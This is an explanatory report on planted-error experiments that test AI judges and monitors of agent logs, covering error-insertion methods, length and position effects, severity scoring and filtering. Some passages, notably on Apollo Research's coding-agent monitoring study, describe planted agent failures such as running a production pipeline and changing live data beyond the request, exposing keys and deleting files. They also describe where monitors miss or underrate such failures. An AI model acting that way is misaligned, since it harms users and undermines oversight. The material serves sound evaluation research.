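# Error-insertion experiments: how transcript length and error position affect AI judges

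## What a planted-error experiment measures

An AI judge is a language model that assesses another system's work by reading a transcript of it. The transcript may be a conversation between a chatbot and a customer, or the log of an agent, a system in which a language model works through a task by calling tools such as a search engine or a database. Researchers call an agent's log a trajectory and count its length in steps, each one a single message or action by the agent.

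Developers want such judges because reading logs by hand is slow. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, had three experts read failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems and mark the step that caused each failure. The experts spent about 84 hours on 184 cases, and each was unsure of between 15 and 30% of their labels.

A planted-error experiment tests whether a judge can detect mistakes in a transcript. The researcher writes a mistake into a transcript at a chosen step, gives the transcript to the judge and checks the answer. The catch rate is the share of faulty transcripts that the judge flags. When the system makes an error by itself (a natural error), somebody has to find it afterwards by reading or re-running the log, and may pick the wrong step. With a planted error, the researcher knows the location and kind from the start, and can move the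 same mistake to another step or add error-free material around it (padding) without changing the rest. The drawback is that planted errors may be unrealistic, and so easier or harder to notice than the ones agents really make.

### A twelve-step example

The following customer-service log is invented. A customer has two open orders, a kettle and a desk lamp, and asks a shop's support agent to cancel the kettle and keep the lamp. The agent then takes twelve steps:

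1. Greets the customer and asks for the account's e-mail address.
2. Looks up the account; the tool finds a match.
3. Lists the open orders; the tool returns 4417 (kettle) and 4471 (lamp).
4. Repeats the request back, kettle cancelled and lamp kept; the customer agrees.
5. Calls the cancellation tool with order number 4471.
6. Tells the customer that the cancellation went through.
7. Looks up the refund policy.
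8. Tells the customer that the refund will arrive within five working days.
9. Changes the phone number on the account, at the customer's request.
10. Confirms the new phone number.
11. Asks whether the customer needs anything else.
12. Says goodbye and closes the case.

The error is at step 5, where the agent cancels the lamp. The clean counterpart is the same log with 4417 at step 5 and a matching tool result. Nothing else has to change, because step 6 does not identify the cancelled order. The error's relative position is 5/12, or about 0.42. Its dependency distance, the number of steps between a fact and the later step that contradicts it, is two, because checking step 5 requires knowing which order number goes with which goods, and that information appears only at step 3.

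### Detecting, locating and naming

Researchers ask judges three questions about a log like this. For detection, the judge answers yes or no to whether anything went wrong in the transcript. The right answer is yes for the version with the planted error and no for the clean one. A judge can get this right by luck, for example by objecting to the refund period at step 8 while overlooking the cancellation.

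Judges also tend to be lenient. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026, *AgentProcessBench*) collected 1,000 agent runs, had experts label all 8,509 steps as correct, neutral or harmful, and asked 20 language models to do the same. The strongest proprietary model and the strongest open one both labelled too many steps correct.

Location asks for the step, and here the right answer depends on a definition. Fan and colleagues score a judge on the first step that the experts marked as harmful. Zhang and colleagues look for the decisive error, which they define by a thought experiment. Let $Z(\tau) = 1$ if a run $\tau$ fails and $0$ if it succeeds, and let $\tau^{(t)}$ be the same run with the action at step $t$ replaced by a correct one and the later steps adjusted to follow from it. Step $t$ holds a decisive error when

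$$Z(\tau) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad Z(\tau^{(t)}) = 0,$$

and if several steps pass this test, the earliest one counts. Step 5 of the invented log passes: put in 4417 and the customer gets what they asked for. Had the agent also misspelt the customer's name at step 1, that slip would be the first error but not the decisive one.

A failure often becomes visible at a later step than the one that caused it. *DeFA* (2026), a method for tracing failures in agent logs, gives an example in which one agent fetches a table of film rankings at step 12, another uses it to compare two rankings at step 16, and step 19 gives the resulting count. The human annotation and the method both attribute the failure to step 16, but a judge that looked only for the wrong answer would name step 19.

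Judges have trouble locating errors. The best judge in Fan and colleagues' test, Google's Gemini 3 Flash with extended reasoning, agreed with the experts on 81.6% of steps but correctly identified the first error in only 65.8% of runs. On Who&When, the dataset that Zhang and colleagues built from their failed runs, the best 2025 method named the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%. *FALAT* (Rafi and Kim, 2026) has since named the right step in 46.0% of cases on the dataset's automatically generated systems and 29.1% on its hand-built one. Every log in Who&When records a failure, so the Who&When results don't measure whether a method can detect a failure.

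Naming an error means identifying what kind of mistake it is. *DeFA* treats this as a separate task from location. The judge first picks the decisive step, then classifies that step's own error from a fixed list. The list matters because one reader could reasonably label step 5 "wrong argument in a tool call" and another "ignored the user's instruction". In a planted-error experiment, the researcher chooses the category beforehand, so the judge's answer can be scored against it even if another label is also reasonable.

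Published benchmarks differ in which of these jobs they test. According to Fan and colleagues' survey of earlier work, judges in ProcessBench give the index of the first error in a mathematical solution, judges in PRMBench identify error types, and judges in AgentRewardBench assess a whole web-browsing run against a rubric. Equally capable judges may therefore score 80% on one benchmark and 30% on another.

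### Why ordinary logs cannot isolate length

Judges do worse on longer natural logs. Zhang and colleagues sorted the logs of their hand-built system by length into five bands, from 5–17 steps up to 93–130. All three of their judging methods became less accurate as the logs grew, and step accuracy in the longest band was close to zero. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports the same tendency. When Fan and colleagues looked only at the longest quarter of runs in each of their task sets, first-error accuracy dropped by 11 to 22 points, depending on the model.

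The long logs in these samples differ from the short ones in several ways besides length. Length may make the judge perform worse, but any of the other differences could produce the same curve.

Accuracy falls on longer logs partly because a random guess is less likely to be right. A judge that picks a step at random is right one time in five on a five-step log and one time in 130 on the longest. In Who&When, random guessing gets 19.06% of steps right on the automatically generated logs, which have at most 10 steps, and 4.16% on the hand-built system's longer logs.

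Longer runs also contain more errors. In the customer-service tasks that Fan and colleagues took from a benchmark called τ²-Bench, failed runs averaged 15.8 agent steps and successful ones 12.6. Experts marked 48% of the steps in failed runs as harmful, against 8% in successful runs, or seven to eight bad steps per failed run and about one per successful run. This overcounts separate mistakes, since the labelling rule also marks later steps that build on an earlier one. A judge looking for the first of eight errors could plausibly pick any of the seven later ones instead. Failed runs were longer than successful ones in three of the four task sets. The exception was BFCL, where a run ends as soon as the agent produces anything other than a tool call, which cuts many failures short.

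Difficulty is probably the most troublesome of these. Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour*, compared successful and failed runs of three coding agents and found the failures consistently longer. Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, checked this on a much larger sample of 9,374 runs by 19 agents, nearly all of which had attempted the same 500 programming tasks. For every agent, failed runs were longer than successful ones, by 14 to 112%. But when they held the task fixed and compared the agents that solved it with those that did not, the result reversed. Successful runs averaged 44.0 steps and failed ones 39.6, and the successes were longer on 263 of 416 tasks. Harder tasks lead to longer runs, but on a given task the better agents often take longer because they read more before editing and test more afterwards.

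A log may be long because the task was hard, in which case its errors may be subtle ones that the judge would have made too. Or it may be long because the agent was careful. Across different tasks, length and accuracy can be only loosely related. In Fan and colleagues' results, Gemini 3 Flash without extended reasoning found the first error in 53.2% of runs on GAIA, a set of web-research questions, and in 56.0% on τ²-Bench, where runs were more than twice as long.

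Position has the same problem. In GAIA and in HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from several Wikipedia articles, a large share of first errors came at step 1, often because the agent wrote a malformed tool call. In τ²-Bench they came later, often as breaches of the shop's or airline's policy. A plot of judge accuracy against error position across these logs would therefore also compare malformed tool calls with policy breaches. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe the general problem with tests built from natural documents. The source determines where the relevant passage appears, so a failure cannot be attributed to the passage's position.

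A planted error avoids this problem by comparing two versions of the same transcript. Padding the invented log from 12 steps to 120 while leaving the wrong cancellation in it keeps the task, the agent and the mistake the same. If the judge catches the error in the short version but misses it in the long one, the padding caused the miss, through either its length or its content.

### From needles to errors

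Planted-error experiments grew out of tests of how well models read. In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Liu, Lin and colleagues gave language models a question together with 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages, exactly one of which contained the answer. They changed the input's length by adding passages and the answer's position by reordering them. Accuracy followed a U-shaped curve, highest when the answer came first or last. Moving the answer could lower the performance of OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo by more than 20%, and at its worst the model did less well than with no passages.

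Later that year Greg Kamradt popularised the "needle in a haystack" test, which hides one fact in a long document and asks a model to retrieve it. His charts, *LLM Context Length Testing*, cover GPT-4 at 15 depths and 15 lengths, up to 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Recall began to fall in the longest documents when the fact was 10–50% of the way through. Planted-error experiments also vary length and depth, but they insert a mistake instead of a fact.

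Liu and Shah (2023), in *ReviewerGPT?*, had already tested planted errors without systematically varying length and error position. They wrote 13 short computer-science papers, put one deliberate error into each, and asked GPT-4 to check the claims. It found 7 of the errors. That count is lenient because they used three prompts with three responses each and counted an error as found if any of the nine responses caught it. With the plainest prompt, GPT-4 found 5. It also occasionally flagged correct passages as wrong. All 13 papers contained errors, so the experiment could not measure how often GPT-4 would wrongly fault a sound paper. Liu and Shah thought its detection rate was comparable to that of human peer reviewers, whom researchers had tested with flawed papers since 1998.

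Models have improved at the reading tests since then. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) reported a near-perfect needle score for a small model, FILM-7B, but warned that the score probably overstated the model's ability. McCammon (2025), in *TimeStampEval*, asked models to find quoted sentences in a 120,000-token transcript of the US Congress, and accuracy was about 95% in the best set-up. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, reran the 20-passage test. The gap between the best and worst positions was 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 in English and 6.8 points for the smallest model they tried.

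Some models still do worse on material in the middle of a long input, though. *MGAL* (2026), a multilingual test on long documents, found accuracy lowest there when the task depended on single words or paragraphs. Zhang, Huang and colleagues placed a school maths problem among solved ones, so the model had to work out an answer rather than copy it. At 64,000 tokens, Xiaomi's MiMo-v2-Flash got 96% right with the problem at the end and 8% with it in the middle. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's accuracy fell by only 4 points. Among the first five models tested, 76% of the wrong answers in the middle position matched the answer to a neighbouring problem. A judge might well make a similar mistake with a customer-service log padded with other people's order numbers.

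Even these tests are easier than a judge's job, because a request to find a quotation supplies the words to look for. The needle also tends to stand out because it is unrelated to the text around it, which *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) gives as a reason why such tests are too easy. A later benchmark, NoLiMa, removes the words that the question and the needle share, but the question still tells the model what to look for. In an example that *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025) quotes from it, the text says that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question asks who has been to Dresden.

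A judge gets no such hint. "Cancel order 4471" looks out of place only when compared with step 3 and the customer's request. If the error is a contradiction between two unidentified steps, a log of $n$ steps has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs that might conflict, which is 66 for the invented log and 7,140 for a version padded to 120 steps. Searching for a known sentence takes only one pass through the log. No judge literally checks every pair, but these counts give some idea of why a model that finds quotations almost perfectly can still miss a false statement.

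Some errors don't contradict anything in the text being judged. In each of the six papers where GPT-4 missed the planted error, Liu and Shah had left out the full proof, so the model needed outside knowledge to see that the claim was false. If the support agent had skipped step 7 and made up a refund period, a judge without the shop's policy would also need outside knowledge to catch the error.

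## Ways to plant an error in a transcript

A researcher can insert an error into a finished transcript or make the error happen while the agent is still working. Editing a finished transcript leaves the later steps unchanged. In a live run, the agent reacts to the error, so the transcript is more coherent, but the researcher has less control over its contents.

### Editing one step

The faulty customer-service log is a copy of the clean one, edited only at step 5. If a judge flags the faulty version and passes the clean one, the edit probably caused the difference, though a judge's answers can also vary from run to run. Editing doesn't require running an agent or rebuilding a shop's order system, so the method also works on logs from systems that the researcher can't access. However, the label doesn't show that the error would have made the task fail, because nobody ran the altered version.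 Failure is a safe assumption for the cancelled lamp, but much less so for a vaguer search at step 7, which might have found the same refund policy anyway.

Most of the problems come from the later steps, because the agent wrote them after doing the right thing. The invented log avoids a contradiction only because step 6 doesn't name the order. If step 6 had said that the kettle was cancelled, the edited log would show the agent cancelling a lamp and then reporting that it had cancelled a kettle. A real agent could do that, but a judge could catch the error by comparing steps 5 and 6, without going back to the order list at step 3. The researcher would then have recorded a dependency distance of two while testing a distance of one.

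Smaller inconsistencies can also reveal the edit. Many tools repeat the request in their reply, so a researcher who changes the call but not the reply leaves a request about 4471 next to an answer about 4417. Call identifiers, timestamps and running totals can also reveal the edit if they are left unchanged. One precaution is a sham edit, in which the same editor also rewrites step 5 of the clean counterpart but keeps it correct, so that both versions contain traces of the editor's writing.

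Code can make the edits automatically. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) defines nine kinds of damage to an agent's run. The judge sees the intact and damaged runs side by side, in both orders, and has to pick the better one.

| Damage | What the code does | What it could do to the clean log |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted argument | Reverses a string or shifts a number | Step 5 cancels 4420 |
| Swapped tool | Substitutes another tool from the same run | Step 5 calls the refund-policy lookup |
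| Invented tool | Inserts a call to a tool that doesn't exist | A call to a "kettle checker" follows step 4 |
| Missing argument | Removes a required argument | Step 5 cancels without an order number |
| Spurious argument | Adds a nonsense field | Step 5 also specifies a colour |
| Dropped step | Deletes a reasoning step before the end | The thinking behind step 5 disappears |
| Corrupted tool result | Alters the text a tool returned | Step 3 returns a garbled order list |
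| Early ending | Cuts the run at its midpoint | The log stops after step 6 |
| Padding | Appends redundant repeated steps | The agent says goodbye three times |

KC labels the intact run as better, which is guaranteed to be correct only if the damage always makes a run worse. It usually does, but stopping the clean log after step 6 still leaves the customer with the kettle cancelled and the lamp on its way, as they asked. Adding an extra colour field might also do no harm, because the tool might ignore it.

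Code of this kind also can't identify which mistakes would be easy to make. Shifting a number turns 4417 into something like 4420, which isn't one of this customer's orders, so a working cancellation tool would have rejected it. Picking 4471 takes some understanding of the log. KC describes its damage as deliberately conservative and says it leaves out subtler faults, such as soft factual errors. The published results cover only the text version of the test, not the nine kinds of damage to agent runs. In the text version, a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, compared intact and damaged answers and preferred the intact one 81.5% of the time in English and 66.0% in Swahili.

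### Replaying a run and letting the agent continue

To use replay on the invented log, the researcher gives the agent its own first four steps unchanged and writes the wrong cancellation as step 5. The cancellation tool runs and cancels the lamp. The agent then writes everything from step 6 onwards itself, so those steps fit the error.

*Who&When Pro* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) replays a successful run exactly up to a chosen step, injects an error there and lets the system carry on. Its dataset is the largest planted-error dataset for agents in this report, with 12,326 failed runs on text, image and video tasks from 26 existing benchmarks. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which trained and tested judges on the text runs, reports that the dataset keeps only injections that turn a success into a failure. Each run is labelled with the responsible agent, the step where the error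 occurred and one of 18 error types.

That rule supports labeling step 5 as the decisive error, because the run succeeded with the original step 5 and failed with the new one, and everything before step 5 was identical. The definition of a decisive error depends on a counterfactual that usually goes untested, but here the successful run provides it. The definition should still be applied only to steps that contain a mistake. If the researcher restarted the agent from step 3 with no injection, it would probably succeed as well, so a purely mechanical test would also label step 3 decisive, even though there was no mistake there to correct.

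An agent that succeeded once may fail on its next try by chance, so a failure after an injected error doesn't prove that the error caused it. Suppose a researcher injects 100 errors, 40 of them ruin the run, and the agent repairs or is unaffected by the other 60. If the agent also fails 10% of the time for unrelated reasons, about 6 of those 60 runs will fail anyway. The researcher then keeps 46 failed runs, and about 6 of them (13%) have the wrong step labeled as the cause. Continuing several times from the same point without an injection would show how large this problem is for a given agent.

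The agent may also repair the error. At step 6 it might read the tool's reply, see "desk lamp", apologise and reinstate the order. The run then succeeds and the researcher discards it. This is reasonable if the aim is to collect failures with known causes, but it leaves only the errors that this particular agent didn't notice or couldn't undo. An agent also has more steps in which to recover from an error at step 2 than from one at step 11, so the surviving errors can be distributed across positions differently from the injected ones. Anyone comparing positions should count the discarded runs at each position as well as the kept ones.

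Replay also makes the transcript match its clean counterpart less closely, because the two conversations differ after the error and may have different lengths. An error planted at step 5 of 12 may end up at step 5 of 20 because the customer complains about it. The complaint also gives the judge extra evidence, since a customer asking where their lamp went strongly suggests an earlier mistake.

Jin and colleagues tested judges on 1,251 of the text runs, asking them to name the step where the error was. The runs are short, averaging 5.9 steps with a maximum of 31, so a random guess was right 25.7% of the time. When three language models read the whole log at once, Qwen3.5-27B got 21.1%, DeepSeek V4 Flash 26.0% and GPT-5.6 Luna 33.3%, so only GPT-5.6 Luna clearly beat guessing. When the same models went through the log one step at a time, deciding at each step whether it was the mistake, they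 got 60.3%, 62.2% and 63.6% respectively.

The planting method probably explains much of that jump. Every step before the planted one comes from a run that succeeded, so a judge reading forward through the log finds few earlier flaws, and the first step that looks wrong is usually the planted error. On Who&When, which has short logs and natural failures, judging step by step improved the same three models' scores by only 5 to 8 points.

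Jin and colleagues don't break down their results by length or position, but their baselines give some evidence about position. Always naming the first step was right in only 7.4% of runs. If the planted errors were spread evenly across the steps, it would be right in around 26%, the same as random guessing. The errors in this set are therefore less likely to be at step 1, perhaps because there is nothing to replay before it. In AFTraj-2K, a dataset that mixes injected and natural failures, none of the 163 failed test runs had its decisive error at the first step. A judge could score higher on such data by learning never to answer "step 1", without reading more carefully. The coding runs in Who&When Pro have at most three steps, so ruling out the first leaves at most two to choose from.

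A breakdown by length would be hard to interpret anyway. The consistently long text runs are the 311 in the "embodied" category, where an agent acts in a simulated physical environment. They average 30 steps, while data-science runs average 3.7. Comparing the two would mean comparing different kinds of task as well as different lengths, which is also the problem with natural logs.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a similar procedure earlier, in *AgenTracer*. They pick a random step in a successful run, have a language model (DeepSeek-R1) corrupt the action there, and re-simulate the rest. If the new run fails, they keep it and stop; otherwise they try another step. Each successful run therefore yields at most one faulty version. Because they choose steps at random, any unevenness in the final error positions comes mostly from keeping only the runs that fail.

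Zhang, Wang and colleagues also work in the other direction, starting from runs that failed naturally. A language model goes through the run from the start, proposing a small correction at each step and re-running the remainder, until a correction turns the failure into a success. They label that step as the error. This is cheaper than the expert annotation used in Who&When, but it depends on how much of the answer the corrections reveal. The correcting model is given the right answer and told not to reveal the complete solution, but a correction that leaks too much at step 2 could make a run succeed even though its real mistake came at step 7, which would put the label on the wrong step.

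The two procedures together produced more than 2,000 labelled runs from six multi-agent systems. On the runs held back for testing, Claude Sonnet 4 named the right step in 11.0% of coding runs, 46.0% of mathematics runs and 29.8% of general agent tasks. These scores pool planted and natural errors, so they don't measure how well the model locates planted ones.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues also trained a small judge on the data, and it beat most of the much larger commercial models of 2025 at locating the natural errors in Who&When. Newer models have caught up. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, report step accuracies of 43–52% on the short logs and 25–39% on the long ones for five recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The small judge scored 37–43% and 21%. Judging by its percentages, the newer test included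 only 28 long logs, so a single log moves a score by almost four points.

### Instructing the agent to err

The researcher can also have the agent write the faulty step 5 itself. Just before the cancellation, the researcher adds a line to the agent's instructions telling it to use the other order's number. The agent then makes the mistake in its own style, with whatever justification it would normally give, and the researcher removes the added line from the log before the judge sees it.

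This method guarantees less than replay does. The researcher knows which agent received the instruction and what kind of error it asked for, but not whether or when the agent complied. The agent may refuse, or it may start too early and read the request back the wrong way round at step 4, where the customer corrects it. It may also reveal the instruction. If its reasoning at step 5 mentions being told to use the other number, removing the instruction won't hide much, and a researcher who then rewrites the reasoning is back to editing. Someone has to read each log to find where the error occurred.

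*Aegis* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combines this approach with direct replacement. A language model, choosing at random, either alters what an agent receives before it acts or replaces what the agent produced. The errors follow a published list of 14 failure types based on more than 150 natural failures. The types include ignoring an assigned role, withholding information from another agent and skipping a check. All the starting runs are successes. Kong and colleagues fix the random seeds and turn off sampling randomness to make unprovoked failures unlikely, and they keep only the 9,533 manipulated runs that fail.

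The labels in *Aegis* name the faulty agent and the type of error, but not the step where the error occurred. One run can contain several faulty agents, and the manipulator can intervene whenever a targeted agent takes a turn, so there may be no single step to name. *Aegis* is therefore useful for studying who failed and how, but of little use for studying error position. It is also a hard test. The best off-the-shelf models scored 42 out of 100 for naming the faulty agents (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 8 for naming both the agent and its error type (OpenAI's o3), using F1, which penalises both misses and false accusations.

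Planted errors can carry a recognisable style. Kong and colleagues fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter open model on this data, and its score for naming the faulty agent rose from 36 to 77 on their own test runs but only from 50 to 51 on the natural failures of Who&When. With further training, scores kept rising on the planted errors but fell on the natural ones after the second pass through the data. They attribute this to the model learning stylistic patterns of the synthetic runs. A judge that has not been trained on such data has less opportunity to learn those patterns, but some errors may still be easy to spot because of how they were written.

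### Corrupting what the agent reads

Agents also fail because something they read was wrong. To plant this kind of failure, the researcher changes a document or a tool's reply without altering the agent itself. In the invented log, the order list at step 3 could come back with the names switched, so that 4417 is listed as the lamp and 4471 as the kettle. The agent then reads the list correctly and cancels 4471, so the customer loses the lamp.

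When the error is planted in an agent's input, the researcher knows exactly which input is false and that the agent didn't make it up. The researcher can also easily vary the distance between the false input and the step that relies on it by delaying when the agent needs the information. But labeling an input as false doesn't show whether the agent used it. For example, the agent might check a false order list against a confirmation e-mail, or never need the list.

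Switching the names at step 3 may also make the error impossible to detect from the transcript alone, because the cancellation at step 5 then agrees with everything else in the log. Unless another step reveals the switch, as a cancellation receipt that says "desk lamp" would, a judge that passes the log has not made a mistake. A researcher who corrupts an input therefore has to include the correct information elsewhere in the log and decide where to put it.

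The experimenter also has to decide which step to label as the error. It could be step 3, which contains the false information, step 5, which does the damage, or any step where the agent could have checked the information and didn't. Researchers already disagree about this for natural errors. The annotators of Who&When located two decisive errors in the output of a computer terminal, but Jin and colleagues dropped both runs from their tests because they count only the model's own actions as candidates.

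A wrong document is the agent's error if the agent chose it, but not if the researcher slipped it in. Zhang, Wang and colleagues describe a run in which the task was to find the region with the highest sales of infant formula in early 2024. At step 2, a web-browsing agent fetched a file with the wrong date, and only evidence at step 11 revealed this. Their trained judge blamed step 2, while a small untrained model blamed a code error at step 6. If the researcher had secretly swapped the file, step 2 would have been a correct request that returned a false result.

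Changing a tool's reply in a finished log, as in KC's corrupted tool result, can make the label wrong. If the names at step 3 of the clean log are switched but step 5 still cancels 4417, the log shows the agent cancelling the lamp. A careful judge will then name step 5 as the error, but the answer key lists step 3. Corrupting inputs is much safer in a live run.

When several answers are defensible, the researcher can choose a rule beforehand and tell it to the judge ("name the first false statement, whoever made it"), or accept any answer from a set. Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FLAWS*, did the latter for errors planted in scientific papers. After each insertion they asked a language model to list every passage that the error affected, and they counted a judge as correct if it pointed to any of them. For the invented log, this could mean accepting step 5 and also step 6, where the agent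 reports the bad cancellation as a success.

### Setting severity and checking plausibility

Planted errors can range from a misspelt name to a deleted account, and their severity affects the catch rate. Many judges give a score instead of a yes or no, and a score above a chosen threshold counts as a flag. If a judge detects an error but rates it too minor to pass the threshold, the error counts as missed.

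*Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), by the safety organisation Apollo Research, is the most detailed attempt so far to control the severity of planted errors. Apollo started with real sessions in which people worked with AI coding agents. A language model edited each session to contain one failure from five groups: exposed passwords and keys, exposed personal data, unwanted deletions, ignored instructions, and general security problems. Each failure had a target severity from 1 (no issue) to 10 (catastrophic and irreversible). The final set has 2,904 sessions.

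Starting from real sessions makes the text around the error realistic, but the edits can still look odd. The editing model sometimes wrote a tool's reply without any call that could have produced it. Apollo Research instructed the model to keep its edits realistic, then ran a filter to remove sessions that seemed implausible. Such a filter catches only the problems its designers thought to look for, so the remaining sessions may still contain subtler signs of editing.

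The severity setting was imprecise too. A model asked for a severity of 6 may write something that deserves a 4. Apollo Research therefore had several models, which knew what failure had been planted, score, review and correct each session, and used the result as the reference. When people checked 100 of these references by hand, they agreed with 99. The researchers note that this method is circular because language models set the standard for other language models. Two of the judges, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, agreed with each other (a rank correlation of 0.93) more closely than any judge agreed with the reference (0.90 at best).

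Sixteen judges then scored the sessions. Each was told which category of failure to look for, but not the specific failure or its location. Opus 4.8 was the best single judge at ranking sessions by severity. GPT-5.5 was about as close to the reference scores as Opus 4.8, off by 0.9 points on average. Averaging the scores of judges from different companies worked better than using any single judge or asking one judge repeatedly. Unwanted deletions were the easiest failures to score for nearly every judge, and ignored instructions were the hardest for most.

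The severity threshold can determine whether a judge counts as catching an error. In one session, the user had asked for a bug fix and some tests, but the agent ran the full production pipeline and changed live data. The reference severity was 8. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 both identified the violation, but Sonnet gave it a 2, because the fix worked and the system was internal, while GPT-5.5 gave it a 7. With a threshold of 7, only GPT-5.5 would count as catching the error. In another session, the agent committed a website token that is public by design. The reference severity was 2, and the scores ranged from 1 to 8.

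Apollo Research reported results only for severity and left yes-or-no detection for a later publication. The results don't cover transcript length or error position. Very severe failures are scarce, with 45 sessions at severity 10, because a catastrophe is hard to insert plausibly into an ordinary coding session. Anyone who wants errors that are both severe and plausible will face the same difficulty.

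Setting the severity of an error as a number in code makes it easier to control, but the number may not mean much. KC runs the text version of *BabelJudge* at two severities, 0.3 and 0.6. For truncation, these are the fractions of sentences that the code removes. For padding, the published formula gives $\lceil s(0.5+s) \rceil$ repeated sentences at severity $s$, which is one sentence at both severities. There is also no obvious way to compare a 60% truncation with a 60% chance of shuffling sentences.

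### Discarding the easy errors

If judges catch nearly every planted error, the experiment can't show whether some judges are better than others or whether log length affects their performance. Researchers therefore often discard the easy errors. *FLAWS* shows the effect of this filtering because Xi and colleagues published the error count at every stage.

One study started with 623 machine-learning papers accepted at a 2025 conference. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 separately listed each paper's main claims and, for each claim, rewrote one or more passages so that the claim no longer held. Editing several passages helps keep later text from contradicting the error. Each model then filtered the errors it had inserted.

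| Errors remaining after each stage | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the errors | 4,025 | 9,154 |
| Removing invalid errors | 4,008 | 9,105 |
| Removing errors the model considers too easy | 3,373 | 1,722 |
| Removing edits that don't match the paper's text | 2,971 | 1,358 |
| Removing errors the model finds when it searches the paper | 1,560 | 632 |
| Removing papers that no longer compile | 1,287 | 468 |

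Xi and colleagues then kept one error per paper for each model, 713 in all. Three researchers checked samples of 59 errors from each model and judged 90% of Gemini's and 97% of GPT-5's to be valid scientific errors. Most of the rejected errors restated an assumption or limitation already in the paper.

The surviving errors are hard to find. Five judges read the altered papers, and each could return up to ten suspect passages. GPT-5 did best, finding 39.1% of the errors. When only the first passage on each list counted, no judge found more than 9%.

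These numbers depend heavily on the filters. GPT-5 wrote more than twice as many errors as Gemini but ended up with fewer than half as many. Most of that difference comes from the stage where each model judges whether its own errors are too easy. GPT-5 rejected 81% of its errors there, and Gemini rejected 16%. The models then searched the papers for their remaining errors and found similar shares, 47% for Gemini and 53% for GPT-5. All five judges later scored lower on GPT-5's errors than on Gemini's. Xi and colleagues say that GPT-5 may write harder errors or may have filtered them more strictly.

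The search stage also makes a judge look worse on the errors it filtered, and Xi and colleagues leave these same-model results out when they rank the judges. Every GPT-5 error in the final set is one GPT-5 had already failed to find, yet it found 31% of them on a second attempt. The conditions differed slightly, since GPT-5 now read a PDF and the scoring was more lenient, but much of the change is probably luck. A model that finds an error on some attempts and not others will miss some easy errors during the search and let them through as hard ones.

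With the discarded errors included, GPT-5 would find roughly two thirds of all the errors it searched for. It found 726 of the 1,358 on its first try, and if it found 31% of the other 632 on a second try, the total would be about 920. The benchmark's 39% is a fair way to compare judges on difficult errors, but it doesn't estimate how often GPT-5 would notice a mistake in a paper.

Filtering out the errors that a model catches can distort the results of experiments on length and position. Suppose the filtering model reads the beginning and end of a long log well and the middle badly. It will leave only subtle errors near the ends, but many obvious ones in the middle. A judge that reads every position equally well would then score best in the middle, and a judge with the same weakness as the filter might score about the same at every position. To avoid this, researchers can filter once, on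 the short version of each log, and use the same surviving errors at every length and position.

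## Varying length and position one at a time

Padding the 12-step log to 120 steps changes more than its length. Let $n$ be the number of steps in a log, $b$ the number before the error and $a$ the number after it. Then

$$n = b + 1 + a,$$

so choosing any two of these fixes the third. The original log has 4 steps before the error and 7 after it. If the researcher adds all 108 new steps at the start, the error has 112 steps before it and 7 after. If they go at the end, it has 4 before and 115 after. Both logs are 120 steps long, and a judge could find the error in one and miss it in the other.

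There are also three ways to measure the error's position. Its absolute position is its step number, $b + 1$, its relative position is $(b+1)/n$, and its distance from the end is $a$. Lengthening a log or moving the error always changes at least two of these.

| What the researcher does | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Adds steps before the error | Distance from the end | Length, absolute position, relative position |
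| Adds steps after the error | Absolute position | Length, relative position, distance from the end |
| Adds steps on both sides in proportion | Relative position | Length, absolute position, distance from the end |
| Moves the error within a log of fixed length | Length | Absolute position, relative position, distance from the end |

Whether to vary length or position depends on why the researcher suspects judges miss errors. If judges lose track of a detail as more text follows it, the researcher should add steps after the error. If they neglect the middle of any long input, the researcher should move the error and keep the length fixed.

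Statistical modelling doesn't solve this problem when the effects are straight lines. Suppose a regression gives separate linear effects $\beta_n$, $\beta_b$ and $\beta_a$ to length, steps before the error and steps after it. Adding any number $c$ to $\beta_n$ and subtracting it from the other two shifts every prediction by $c(n-b-a) = c$, which the intercept absorbs, so infinitely many sets of effects fit the data equally well. A researcher can estimate the effects of text before and after the error, but not a third, separate effect of length. Curved effects, such as a dip in the middle, don't have this problem.

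### A grid for the cancelled lamp

To build a grid from the invented log, the researcher can add padding between steps 2 and 3, before the agent lists the orders, and between steps 10 and 11, before it wraps up. Steps 3 to 10 move as a block, so the wrong cancellation has the same wording and the same dependency distance of two in every cell.

Because of the block, the error can't come before step 5 or within the last seven steps. In the 12-step log, it can only go at step 5. In a 40-step log, it can go anywhere from step 5 to step 33. The grid below uses four lengths and five relative positions. Each cell gives the step that holds the error, with the number of steps after it in brackets.

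| Log length | 20% | 35% | 50% | 65% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 steps | 8 (32) | 14 (26) | 20 (20) | 26 (14) | 32 (8) |
| 80 steps | 16 (64) | 28 (52) | 40 (40) | 52 (28) | 64 (16) |
| 160 steps | 32 (128) | 56 (104) | 80 (80) | 104 (56) | 128 (32) |
| 320 steps | 64 (256) | 112 (208) | 160 (160) | 208 (112) | 256 (64) |

Each row holds length constant and each column holds relative position constant. A few pairs of cells instead hold the error's step number constant. For example, the error is at step 32 in both the 40-step log (80%) and the 160-step log (20%). If the researcher uses the same padding in the same order, the two logs are identical up to the error and differ only in what follows it, which is 8 steps in the shorter log and 128 in the longer one. A lower catch rate in the longer log would then come from the steps after the error.

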